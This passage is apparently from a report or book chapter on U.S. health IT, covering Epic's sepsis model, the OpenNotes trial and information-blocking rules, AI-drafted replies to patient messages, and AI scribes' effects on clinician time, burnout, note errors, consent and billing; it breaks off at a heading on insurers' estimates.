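The measure Epic used suited its interest in getting hospitals to adopt the model. Using billing codes and clinicians' own actions to identify sepsis gave a high AUROC, which made it look as if the model would catch patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss. There's no evidence that Epic chose the measure to mislead anyone. It was conventional and easy to apply, and hospitals could have asked what it meant.

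The lack of local checks probably did the most damage. A hospital could have run the model for a few months without showing its alerts to staff, as Mass General Brigham later did with the new version, and compared the alerts with what clinicians already knew. This would have revealed the false alarms, and that the performance measure made the model look better than it was, before any nurse had to answer an alert. Many small hospitals don't have the staff for such a test, but Epic or a group of customers could have done it for them and published the results.

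The 2021 figures are for a model that Epic has since replaced, although many hospitals were slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version reduces deaths, and they call for research on that question.

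## Giving patients the right to read their notes

Patients had no say in whether their hospital used Epic's sepsis model. They have had more success in getting access to their own records, even though many hospitals and vendors had shown little interest in offering it. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already gave Americans a right to copies of their records, but a hospital could take 30 days to answer a request. That is too slow for a patient who wants to check what her doctor said the day before about her tablets.

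### The OpenNotes trial

In 2010, three health systems began testing what would happen if doctors invited patients to read the notes written about them. The OpenNotes trial took place at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital; Geisinger, a group of mostly rural practices in Pennsylvania; and Harborview, a Seattle hospital that serves many poor patients. After a doctor signed a note, the patient was supposed to get an email with word that it was on the patient portal, a website where patients can see parts of their record. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, provided most of the money.

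Delbanco, Walker and colleagues, in *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors’ Notes*, published the results in 2012. The trial ended with 105 primary care doctors, and 13,564 of their patients had at least one note to read. Many doctors had expected trouble, especially those who declined to take part. These are the answers from Pennsylvania:

| Effect of open notes, according to doctors | Declined to join (forecast) | Joined (forecast) | Joined (afterwards) |
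|---|---|---|---|
| Visits take significantly longer | 71% | 32% | 5% |
| More time on patients' questions between visits | 84% | 45% | 0% |
| More time writing notes | 65% | 36% | 14% |
| Less candid notes | 61% | 32% | 9% |

In the final survey, the 32% of doctors who couldn't say how many of their patients read notes were not asked about time spent between visits. But a doctor who hasn't noticed any patients reading notes probably isn't getting many questions from those who do. The message logs are consistent with the survey. Patients in Boston and Pennsylvania sent about as many messages during the trial as in the year before. Harborview's portal had no messaging.

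More than 80% of the patients in Boston and Pennsylvania opened at least one note, as did 47% in Seattle. Most of the readers who answered a survey said they felt more in control of their care. Between 60% and 78% of those on medication, depending on the site, said they took it more reliably. At most 8% at any site said the notes worried, confused or offended them. Yet 42% of the Pennsylvania doctors thought patients worried more. These findings could both be true, since a doctor might give that answer after seeing only a few anxious patients.

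About a fifth of the doctors said they would prefer not to continue, but none of those in Boston and Pennsylvania stopped when they got the chance.

The doctors were volunteers, and only 41% of the patients answered the survey. In Pennsylvania, the trial invited only portal users, about a fifth of the doctors' patients. Harborview left out 1,023 people, most of them with major mental illness or substance abuse. The trial is therefore good evidence that willing doctors can open their notes without much extra work, but weaker evidence that doing so improves patients' health.

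Some doctors also changed what they wrote. A few stopped noting diagnoses to consider at the next visit, though another clinician might have found them useful. Others wrote "body mass index" instead of "obesity" to avoid offending patients, although one patient joined Weight Watchers after reading the words "mildly obese".

### From volunteers to a legal duty

All three institutions later let patients read notes from nearly all their clinicians. *OpenNotes After 7 Years* surveyed patients at these institutions, and more than 16,000 of the 22,947 who had read a note said reading notes was very important for looking after their health. Only 22% of those invited replied. Clinicians were positive but less enthusiastic. In *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients*, 74% of about 1,600 clinicians thought open notes were a good idea. Among those who knew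 their patients were reading their notes, 61% would recommend the practice to colleagues elsewhere.

Other hospitals could still keep their notes closed. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took away much of that choice by prohibiting "information blocking". Information blocking is any practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires the practice or an exception applies. The exceptions include preventing harm, protecting privacy and refusing requests that aren't feasible.

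ONC's detailed rules took effect in April 2021. Since October 2022, they have covered essentially all electronic information used to make decisions about a patient, including notes and test results. Many clinics used to hold lab results until a doctor had approved them. *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026) lists this delay among the habits most likely to lead to a complaint. A clinic is safest releasing a result as soon as it is ready, even if the doctor hasn't seen it.

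Epic asked the government to delay the rules in January 2020, saying that they put patients' privacy at risk. The health secretary, Alex Azar, called such objections "scare tactics" from defenders of an "outdated status quo", according to *HHS Stands Behind Final Rules on Interoperability of Patient Data* (Inserro, 2020). Epic had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it also had a point, since a hospital can't control what happens to a record after the patient sends it to an outside app.

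### Who gained from withholding records

Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026), a law firm's advisory, lists the practices that worried federal policymakers: restrictive contracts, proprietary connections between systems, excessive fees and strategic delays. A vendor could charge other companies for access to its customers' data. It could also keep customers by making their records hard to move, as Practice Fusion allegedly did by disabling its export feature. Hospitals could benefit too, because patients have a reason to stay if their scans are hard to transfer. If a patient leaves anyway, her new hospital may repeat the scans and bill for them.

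It is hard to establish how much money anyone made this way, and many delays aren't strategic. For example, Reynolds mentions practices where the front desk sends every request for records to a fax machine, which probably doesn't make them any money.

### Enforcement in 2026

Vendors and data exchange networks can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to OIG and ONC's *Enforcement Alert* (2025). Doctors and hospitals face no fines but can lose Medicare money, and ONC will publish their names. A vendor is liable if it should have known that a practice was likely to interfere with access, whereas doctors and hospitals are liable only if they knew that the practice was unreasonable.

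For years, the government penalised nobody. In September 2025, HHS (2025), the federal health department, announced a "crackdown", and in February 2026 ONC said it had begun sending formal notices to EHR vendors. According to Healthcare Dive, the head of ONC said nobody should "be able to hoard health information for their own gain". A vendor can contest a notice. If ONC still finds a violation, the two agree on a plan to correct it, and ONC would withdraw the product's certification only if the vendor failed to follow the plan.

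The government had received 1,888 reports of suspected information blocking when ONC posted *Information Blocking Claims* in spring 2026. By 31 July, the total had passed 2,500, according to *Information Blocking Enforcement Has Arrived*, a guide from the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer. Patients had made 1,554 of these reports, and 1,938 were about doctors, hospitals and other care providers, but nobody had yet received a public penalty.

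The complaints are only allegations. They may also understate the vendors' role, because a patient who can't get her records deals with the clinic's front desk and can't see a vendor's fee or a missing export function. Data exchange between organisations shows some signs of improvement. Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, reports that fewer companies may now be obstructing it, although some may do so frequently.

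ONC had also proposed narrowing some of the exceptions, partly because it suspected that companies were citing one of them to justify contract terms that the exception had never covered. It postponed those proposals when it issued its HTI-5 rule in October 2026 (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

A new rule shortens the deadline for answering patients' requests under the older HIPAA right, but this will do little for patients if hospitals can miss the deadline without consequences. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that from July 2027 hospitals and doctors will have to respond within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible extension of 30 days. Fisher (2026), in *Record Access Remains an Issue*, notes that HIPAA settlements have slowed significantly and that the first one of 2026 over access to records came only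 in late August.

### Medication, mistakes and bad news

The trial's finding on medication has some support beyond patients' own reports. *Sharing Physician Notes Through an Electronic Portal* compared patients at Geisinger and linked shared notes to better adherence. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so part of the difference may be because the patients with shared notes were already more conscientious.

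A patient can also spot mistakes that a busy clinician would miss, such as a drug she stopped taking last year that a template keeps copying into her notes. Delbanco and colleagues left open whether this would reduce medical errors.

The trial's low figures for worry don't show whether immediate test results do harm, because its patients were reading notes that their doctor had written after seeing them. A scan report may arrive with no explanation. Under the current rules, a patient could learn from the portal on a Friday evening that she probably has cancer, and not reach her doctor until Monday. Delbanco and colleagues expected that even notes would upset some patients. They suggested that doctors talk frankly with these patients, or agree with them beforehand that some things are best left unread.

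Access is also unequal in practice. Many Harborview patients had no computer of their own and were new to portals, which probably helps explain why fewer of them opened a note. In the later survey of the three systems, 77% of the patients who replied were white and 73% were 45 or older.

### AI replies to patients' messages

Most portals also let patients write to their doctors, and these messages have become a heavy burden. Open notes are probably not the main cause, since they didn't increase messages in the trial. The big jump came early in the pandemic. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase at 157%. That may be a misreading, since Lubell's figure was a 57% increase, which would bring messages to 157% of the earlier level. Releasing results immediately may well add to the load, because patients often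 write to ask about their tests.

Hospitals can hire people to handle messages, as some of UCSF's clinics did. But staff are expensive, and several large health systems have turned to AI instead. A language model reads the patient's message, often with parts of the record, and drafts a reply. The clinician can edit the draft or write a new reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that most of the tests in working clinics used Epic's inbox with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

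Clinicians in these tests ignored most of the drafts. Hu and colleagues report that clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts in three tests, and in one test sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. The drafts didn't reliably save time either. Garcia and colleagues found no change in how long clinicians spent reading or writing messages, although they felt less burdened and less exhausted. In the only randomised study in the review, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies.

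*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a hospital in a non-English-speaking country, found higher use, with clinicians starting from the draft for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when the draft was good, but the extra reading cancelled out the time saved.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and doctors judged that about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. A clinician is supposed to catch these before sending, but careful checking uses up the time the draft was meant to save. Today's models are much better than GPT-4 and probably make fewer such mistakes. That would make drafts more useful, but it could also make clinicians less careful about checking them.

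Patients can't easily tell whether AI wrote a reply. In a study by Nov and colleagues, 392 members of the public could distinguish AI replies from human ones only about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Cavalier and colleagues showed replies to 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee, who preferred the AI-drafted ones but were slightly less satisfied when told AI was involved. A hospital therefore has a small incentive not to tell patients about the AI. Hu and colleagues call for practical guidelines on telling patients when AI is used, which suggests hospitals had no common practice.

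### Why open notes lasted

Open notes cost hospitals very little. Letting a patient read a note doesn't change the bill, and HITECH had already encouraged hospitals to set up portals. Hospitals could even benefit commercially, since nearly 90% of the patients surveyed in the trial said that open notes would influence their choice of doctor or health plan. Hospitals might have resisted much harder if open notes had reduced their revenue.

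The trial helped because doctors who took part could answer other doctors' main objection from experience. One participant had feared longer notes and more messages, but concluded that "it was not a big deal." Evidence alone couldn't force an unwilling hospital to share notes, however. The law extended access to patients whose doctors would never have volunteered, and it gave those patients somewhere to complain, though they still have to notice the problem and report it themselves.

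Neither the trial nor the law changed the purpose of the note. Several doctors in the trial objected that one document can't meet the needs of billing, other doctors and patients. Patients now have a right to read notes that doctors still write partly to justify a price. About 60% of patients thought they should be able to add comments to a note, but only about a third of doctors agreed. A third of patients wanted to approve its contents, and at least 85% of doctors opposed that.

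## AI scribes: what clinicians and patients get

Patients can now read their doctors' notes, and in many American clinics an AI scribe writes the first draft. It records the consultation and turns the conversation into a note, which the clinician checks and signs. Hospitals usually buy the scribes, as they bought EHRs, but this time many clinicians wanted the product.

### From the conversation to the signature

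*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) describes how doctors at UCSF, the San Francisco health system, use a scribe on a smartphone:

1. The doctor asks the patient, and anyone else in the room, for consent to record.
2. If they agree, the doctor starts the recording and holds the consultation as usual.
3. The software transcribes the speech, and a language model drafts each section of the note and a set of instructions for the patient.
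4. The drafts appear in the patient's EHR soon after the recording ends.
5. The doctor reviews the drafts, edits them and signs.

Without a scribe, the doctor types during the visit or reconstructs it later from memory and rough notes. About 15% of UCSF's outpatient doctors used to have a human scribe, but providing one for every doctor would cost too much.

Hospitals have adopted AI scribes quickly. In one sample of 2,784 American hospitals that use Epic, 62% had adopted one by 2025, according to Rollins School of Public Health's *Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Hospitals Using Epic Have Adopted Ambient AI*. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that larger and financially stronger hospitals were more likely to have one.

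A hospital can have an AI scribe that few of its doctors use. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) cites an AMA survey from January and February 2026 in which 28% of clinicians used AI for notes or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that doctors' general use of AI rose sharply later in the year, so the share using it for notes or billing codes is probably higher now.

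Uptake varies a lot between health systems. Stanford expected 30% of its clinicians to adopt a scribe, but 48% did (Bruce, *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned*, 2026). Vanderbilt offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025, and eleven weeks later they were using it for 20.1% of visit notes (Vanderbilt University, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, 2026).

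### How much time scribes save

In simulated consultations, an AI scribe cut the time clinicians spent on documentation by 69.1% (*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*), but the time savings in real clinics have been much smaller.

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, Nabla cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025)).

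UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors given the AI scribe Nabla became 41 seconds faster per note, while the control group became 18 seconds faster. The scribe itself therefore saved about 23 seconds per note. The doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits, so it probably saved more time per note in the visits where they used it.

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe called Abridge, randomly assigning them to start in one of three waves. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a time saving of 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, reports 30 minutes.

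The largest first-year results come from Kaiser Permanente, a health system that also runs its own insurance plans. Between October 2023 and December 2024, 7,260 of its doctors in Northern California used a scribe in 2,576,627 visits and saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation. That is about 22 seconds per visit, or just over two hours per doctor in 15 months. The heaviest users saved much more than the rest.

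Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues made the widest comparison, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*. They followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, all of which used Epic. Between 2023 and 2025, 1,809 of the clinicians got a scribe, and the study compared how working time changed for those with and without one. The time columns below show minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care, and an asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

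| Clinicians who got a scribe | Writing notes | All EHR time | EHR time outside scheduled hours | Visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −16.0 | −13.4 | −3.1* | +0.49 |
| Primary care | −26.9 | −25.0 | −3.4* | +0.18* |
| Attending doctors (fully trained) | −13.3 | −8.2 | +0.2* | +0.24* |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −27.6 | −39.3 | −19.7 | +1.94 |
| Those who used it in at least half their visits | −27.3 | −21.3 | −5.5* | +1.02 |

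Clinicians with AI scribes saved an average of 10% of their time on notes and 3% of their total time in the EHR. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and those who expected to benefit most may have been more likely to choose one. Rotenstein also sits on an advisory board at Augmedix, a medical documentation company, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.

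The lack of a clear effect on after-hours work matters because doctors complain most bitterly about evening work. However, Rotenstein and colleagues did find a significant reduction when they left out either of two centres or used another statistical method. Kaiser's doctors also spent less time in the EHR outside 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and Jefferson Health, a system based in Philadelphia, reported a fall of up to 16.6% (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*).

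*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the Wisconsin trial's apparent reduction in after-hours work was no longer significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations. Scribes probably reduce evening work for some clinicians, but the average reduction is small.

### Why burnout falls more than the minutes

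Clinicians report much larger benefits than these figures suggest. Among 263 clinicians at six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe (*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*). At Mass General Brigham, it fell from 52.6% to 30.7% in 84 days (Shryock 2026, *Your AI scribe is saving you time*). At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, the share of clinicians who thought their way of documenting was good for their well-being rose from 1.6% to 32.3% (*Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*).

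These surveys compared clinicians before and after they got a scribe, without a control group. The Mass General Brigham and Emory surveys covered people who had used the scribe for at least 42 days (HealthDay's *Ambient documentation technology helps to reduce clinician burnout* (2025)), so they would exclude anyone who stopped using it sooner.

The randomised trials also found benefits, though more modest ones at UCLA. Doctors there with either scribe improved by about 7% on a burnout questionnaire compared with the control group. Those with DAX improved at least as much as those with Nabla, even though DAX saved no measurable time. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% before the scribe to 35.4% with it, but professional fulfilment didn't improve significantly.

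*Subjective and Objective Impacts* provides the most direct comparison of perceived and measured time savings, using data from 310 UCSF doctors. In a survey about three months after they started using the scribe, 86.5% said it reduced their documentation time. But the savings they reported were not significantly associated with the savings measured in the EHR's audit log. A doctor whose documentation time hadn't changed still had a 31% predicted chance of saying that the scribe had cut it "significantly".

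One explanation is that a scribe makes the work easier without making it much shorter. A doctor may find the day less tiring if she doesn't have to remember the whole conversation until she can write it down. The UCLA doctors reported a lower mental workload. Checking a draft may also be less unpleasant than typing for the same four minutes, but the audit log records both as time in the note.

Expectation probably also explains some of the improvement. Clinicians know whether they have a scribe, and many had been looking forward to it, so even a randomised trial can't remove this effect from their questionnaire answers. Follow-up was also short. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, pooled the burnout results and concluded that a new clinic introducing a scribe might see no benefit. Most of the studies it reviewed tested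 just two products, Abridge and DAX.

Still, burnout is a feeling, so a doctor's report of feeling less exhausted counts as evidence of less burnout even if the log shows no time saved. Problems arise when a manager takes that report to mean the doctor has spare time.

### Who gets the time saved

Clinicians in the five-centre study spent 16 fewer minutes writing notes but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall. They probably spent the difference on other EHR work, such as answering messages and checking test results. That may be better for patients than a longer note, but time spent this way doesn't shorten the clinician's day.

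Clinicians seem to use some of the time a scribe saves to give patients more attention. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), trained observers at a Singapore hospital timed nine clinicians in 169 consultations, with and without a scribe. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and the share of the consultation with eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. The visits were no shorter, and the clinicians didn't get through patients any faster.

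The employer gets some of the benefit through extra visits. The five-centre study found that each clinician with a scribe had about one more visit every two weeks and brought in $167 more a month at Medicare's rates. None of the centres required clinicians with a scribe to see more patients. The researchers thought the extra revenue might come from visits in previously unused time or from higher billing levels.

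By a rough calculation, an average clinician who sees patients three full days a week would save about 48 minutes on notes. If visits last 20 minutes, half an extra visit a week would take ten of those minutes, plus a few more for the paperwork. Most of the saved time therefore didn't go to the employer, at least in the first months. But nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who saved much more time than average, also took on nearly two extra visits a week.

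Employers have a financial reason to ask doctors to see more patients. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) puts the price of commercial scribes at $99 and up, so the extra revenue might cover a cheap subscription but not an expensive one. The UCSF researchers point out that a health system makes a financial return only if clinicians use the saved time for billable work. They warn that asking doctors to see more patients could cancel out the gains in well-being. Doctors who felt they had saved time often hadn't, so a higher target for everyone would apply to many who have no time to spare.

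Kaiser has less reason to want extra visits, because its own insurance plans pay for most of its care in advance. UW Health saved $4.4 million after it introduced the AI scribe, as the number of clinicians using human scribes who listened in remotely fell from 250 to 35. The human scribes lost that work, and studies of clinicians' well-being don't include them.

### What patients notice

Patients mostly notice small changes. In Kaiser's survey of 118 patients after a visit with a scribe, more than a third said the doctor spent more time than usual speaking directly to them, while 56% saw no effect. About half thought the doctor looked at the screen less. In Singapore, 27 of 39 patients agreed that the doctor had focused on them more.

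UW Health's researchers interviewed 20 patients, who described attentive clinicians, clearer explanations and more readable notes. The researchers had invited 856 people, so these 20 may have been unusually interested in the subject. Patients who read their notes on a portal may also have longer notes to read. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study that linked AI scribes to less time spent on documentation and longer notes. American notes were already long, and every later reader has to get through the added text.

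### Errors in the signed note

The UCLA doctors said that clinically significant mistakes occurred "occasionally", most often missing information or wrong pronouns. They reported one mild safety incident in two months.

Shryock cites an evaluation of AI-drafted notes that doctors had already reviewed. Of these, 18% left something out and 11.5% contained a hallucination, a statement the software had made up. Most of these errors were minor, and 94.7% of the notes had no significant error. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would sign about one note a day with a significant error. Notes that doctors write unaided also contain errors, so these figures don't show that scribes make records worse.

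Other checks were more favourable but less demanding. Kaiser's team scored 35 AI-generated transcripts at an average of 48 out of 50. UW Health's project used a language model to grade 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. A language model grading a note can miss the same things as the model that wrote it.

Doctors are supposed to review each AI-written note as a safeguard, but that review gets weaker as the software gets better. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, asked whether he would read the 50th note attentively after 49 perfect ones, and answered, "If I'm human, the answer is no." UCSF has no technical check that a doctor has read a note before signing it.

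Kaiser Permanente doesn't keep its AI scribe recordings, according to its paper *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*. This protects patients' privacy, because a hacker can't steal a deleted recording, but it also means nobody can check a note against the conversation. If a patient denies mentioning the heavy drinking recorded in her note, the clinic has no recording to settle the dispute. GAO reports that some other tools don't keep recordings or transcripts either, and that few independent studies of accuracy exist.

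Testing a scribe once before buying it doesn't solve this, because the vendor can change the product afterwards. Afshar and Baumann warn that hospitals don't control updates and can get sudden ones without notice. They built a system to detect unexpected changes in how clinicians use the scribe and how long they spend on notes. Patients can also catch errors, because they were at the visit and can now read the note. This only helps if they open the portal and the clinic corrects the errors they report.

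If an error causes harm, the clinician who signed the note will usually be liable. Shryock reports that vendors typically limit their own liability for documentation errors in their contracts, much as EHR vendors did with "hold harmless" clauses. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that no malpractice case over an AI scribe had become public by September 2026, though a lawyer and doctor quoted there cautioned that this doesn't mean there are none.

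### Consent to recording

Most patients agree to an AI scribe when a clinician asks. Fewer than 10% declined at UCLA. In the Wisconsin trial, 99.92% agreed and 22 patients declined. Differences in how clinicians asked or how researchers counted refusals probably explain most of the gap, since patients in the two places are unlikely to differ that much. Two-thirds of the Kaiser patients were comfortable with the scribe, and 8% felt some discomfort.

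A patient may also agree to be recorded because refusing feels awkward when she is about to ask the doctor for help. She may not know where the recording goes or how long the vendor keeps it. Baum (2026), in *Patient perspective on AI scribes*, argues that patients accept scribes if the doctor handles the conversation well, and provides a sample consent form. Consent practices vary, however, and GAO warns that some patients may not learn they are being recorded.

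In California, patients have filed proposed class actions against three health systems, Sharp HealthCare, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. According to Shryock, they allege that the systems used an AI scribe to record visits without consent, in breach of state privacy law. The allegations have not been proven. The health systems chose the scribe and decided how staff would ask for permission.

### A tool that users wanted

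Scribes seem to differ from the EHR, which purchasers imposed on clinicians who disliked it. About 70% of UCSF's doctors use a scribe, and about 90% of those say they love it. Wachter thinks UCSF might lose "a fair number of doctors" if it turned the scribe off. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, nearly all of the ten clinicians said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost their scribe.

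Clinicians can also refuse to use a scribe. Use is voluntary at Kaiser and UCSF, and a UCSF doctor can decide visit by visit. Norwegian hospital doctors had less power over Epic. Because clinicians have this choice, their usage is evidence of how useful they find scribes. In the five-centre study, only about 32% of those who got a scribe used it in at least half their visits, so many evidently found it unsuitable for much of their work. In a webinar poll of 103 physicians, 42% said a scribe saved them no time on a typical day.

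Clinicians can usually decide whether to use the scribe, but their organisation decides which one to buy and what to expect in return. Shryock quotes Sarah Matt, a physician, who says many frontline clinicians had no say in the scribe's introduction.

Another, less flattering explanation for the scribes' popularity is that American hospitals bought EHRs that made notes laborious, under payment rules that reward detail, and now pay other companies to relieve doctors of the work. Scribes don't change the purpose of the note. They may also weaken the pressure for reform, because hospitals have less reason to shorten notes once doctors stop complaining about their length.

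The Singapore results suggest that American billing is only part of the reason scribes help. Clinicians there work outside that system, yet they still spent over five minutes documenting each consultation and gained from a scribe. Consultations have to be recorded in any health system, and few doctors enjoy typing the notes. Scribes therefore meet a real need, though American purchasers and payers made it larger.

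The choice may also move back towards the EHR vendor. In February 2026, Epic launched its own scribe inside its record system (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*). A hospital can add it without connecting an outside product, which was also part of the appeal of Epic's sepsis model. If the hospital then cancels another vendor's contract to save money, its doctors will lose the scribe they had chosen to use.

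## AI scribes: what happens to the bills

The note an AI scribe drafts also helps justify the bill, so software that doctors wanted for relief from paperwork can bring in money for their employers. Insurers blame scribes and related coding tools for billions of dollars in extra spending. Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker and that the software records conditions doctors used to leave out. Researchers had much the same argument about EHRs, but the new tools can search a whole chart for billable conditions in a way the older software couldn't.

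### From a fuller note to a higher bill

Suppose the woman with diabetes and high blood pressure discusses both illnesses with her doctor, who writes the note that evening and mentions only the diabetes. That note supports billing for a low-level visit. A scribe's draft would probably include the blood pressure too and so support billing for a moderate visit, the level her care justified.

The software can also overstate the doctor's work. If a patient mentions that her cardiologist manages her blood pressure, and the draft presents this as an assessment by the doctor she is seeing, the note supports a higher billing level than the visit justified.

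In hospitals, separate coding software often does the next step. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association describes tools that scan a patient's notes, laboratory results and list of known problems, then propose extra diagnoses that could move the stay into a higher-paying DRG. For example, if a woman loses blood while giving birth and a test shows she is short of red blood cells, the tool may suggest "acute posthemorrhagic anemia", which can count as a complication. Somebody still has to judge whether her blood loss was serious enough for that diagnosis. According to GAO, coding tools can also generate the insurance claim automatically.

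Vendors advertise the extra revenue. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that the scribe company Ambience said in its marketing that year that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance", meaning billing and collection, whereas earlier marketing had been about saving doctors time. One seller of medical coding software promises hospitals five dollars back for every dollar they spend.

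### An example at Medicare's rates

Suppose four doctors share a practice with 10,000 Medicare visits a year from established patients. They start using a scribe, and 5% of the visits move from low to moderate. At the 2026 rates, the money works out as follows:

| | Each visit that moves up | 500 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Practice's extra revenue | $40.42 | $20,210 |
| Patients' share (a fifth) | $8.08 | $4,042 |
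| Medicare's share | $32.34 | $16,168 |

A scribe at $99 a month per doctor would cost the practice $4,752 a year, so the practice would net about $15,000 even if the scribe saved no time. Few patients would question an extra $8, and many have supplementary insurance that pays their share.

### Evidence from doctors' offices

The most careful study of scribes and billing is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), from UCSF. It analysed 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors between January 2023 and April 2025, and compared the change in billing among the 698 doctors who got a scribe with the change among the 867 who did not.

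The doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units (the units Medicare uses to price services) a week. That is worth $3,044 a year for each doctor at Medicare's 2025 rates. They also had 0.80 more visits a week, although UCSF hadn't asked them to see more patients.

The extra visits could explain most of the gain. A low-level office visit is worth about 2.85 units, so 0.8 extra visits would add nearly 2.3, more than the whole increase. Both estimates are imprecise, and visits in hospital-owned clinics can count for fewer units, but there isn't much left for higher coding to explain. The study's separate estimate was a rise of 0.04 units per visit, or about $1.34 at 2026 rates. Billing one visit in 30 as moderate instead of low would raise the average per visit by the same amount.

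Doctors chose whether to use the scribe, so those who did may have differed from the rest. However, the two groups' billing had followed similar trends beforehand. The researchers work at UCSF, which gains from the extra revenue. They say more research is needed to establish whether the increase reflects more services, accurate coding or upcoding.

Insurers didn't deny more of these doctors' claims, but this is weak evidence that the codes were right. An insurer can pay for a cheaper code instead of denying the claim, and the data end before October 2025, when Cigna, a large insurer, began automatically reducing many claims.

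Much larger figures come from vendors. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports on a January workshop of hospital leaders, insurers, technology companies, investors and federal officials. It cites a health system where revenue rose by $1,004 per clinician per month after it introduced a scribe, with 7% more level 4 (moderate) visits and 5% more level 5 (high) visits among established patients. The figure comes from case studies of the scribe vendor Suki that KLAS Research prepared and Suki distributes. KLAS's involvement gives it some credibility, but a vendor has an incentive to publicise the customers that gained the most. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) repeated the figure in October.

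| Evidence | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| Study of five academic centres, at Medicare's rates | About $2,000 |
| UCSF study, at Medicare's rates | $3,044 |
| Suki case study | About $12,000 |
| Ambience's claim for its own scribe | $13,000 |

Private insurers pay more than Medicare, but not four times as much, so their rates explain only part of the gap between the academic and vendor figures.

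At the workshop, insurers said coding intensity rose as soon as hospitals switched the tools on. Axios reports that hospitals there agreed it had risen, but that good data for 2025 weren't yet available to confirm this.

### Six health systems with scribes

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the health data company Trilliant Health, studied six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the moderate or high level rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new patients, depending on the system.

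The study had no comparison group of health systems without scribes, and most of the period it covered was before scribes were common. The billing rules for office visits also changed in 2021. Trilliant's own earlier research found that the share of visits to doctors' offices billed as moderate rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. The six systems may therefore have been following a national trend.

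Trilliant thinks fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would require some kind of conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But vendors competing for the same hospitals all have a reason to adjust their software towards higher codes, and they could do so without conspiring. Trilliant also suggests that payers check claims against the scribe's record of the visit. This would be a good test, but Kaiser and some vendors don't keep the recordings.

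### The insurers' estimates

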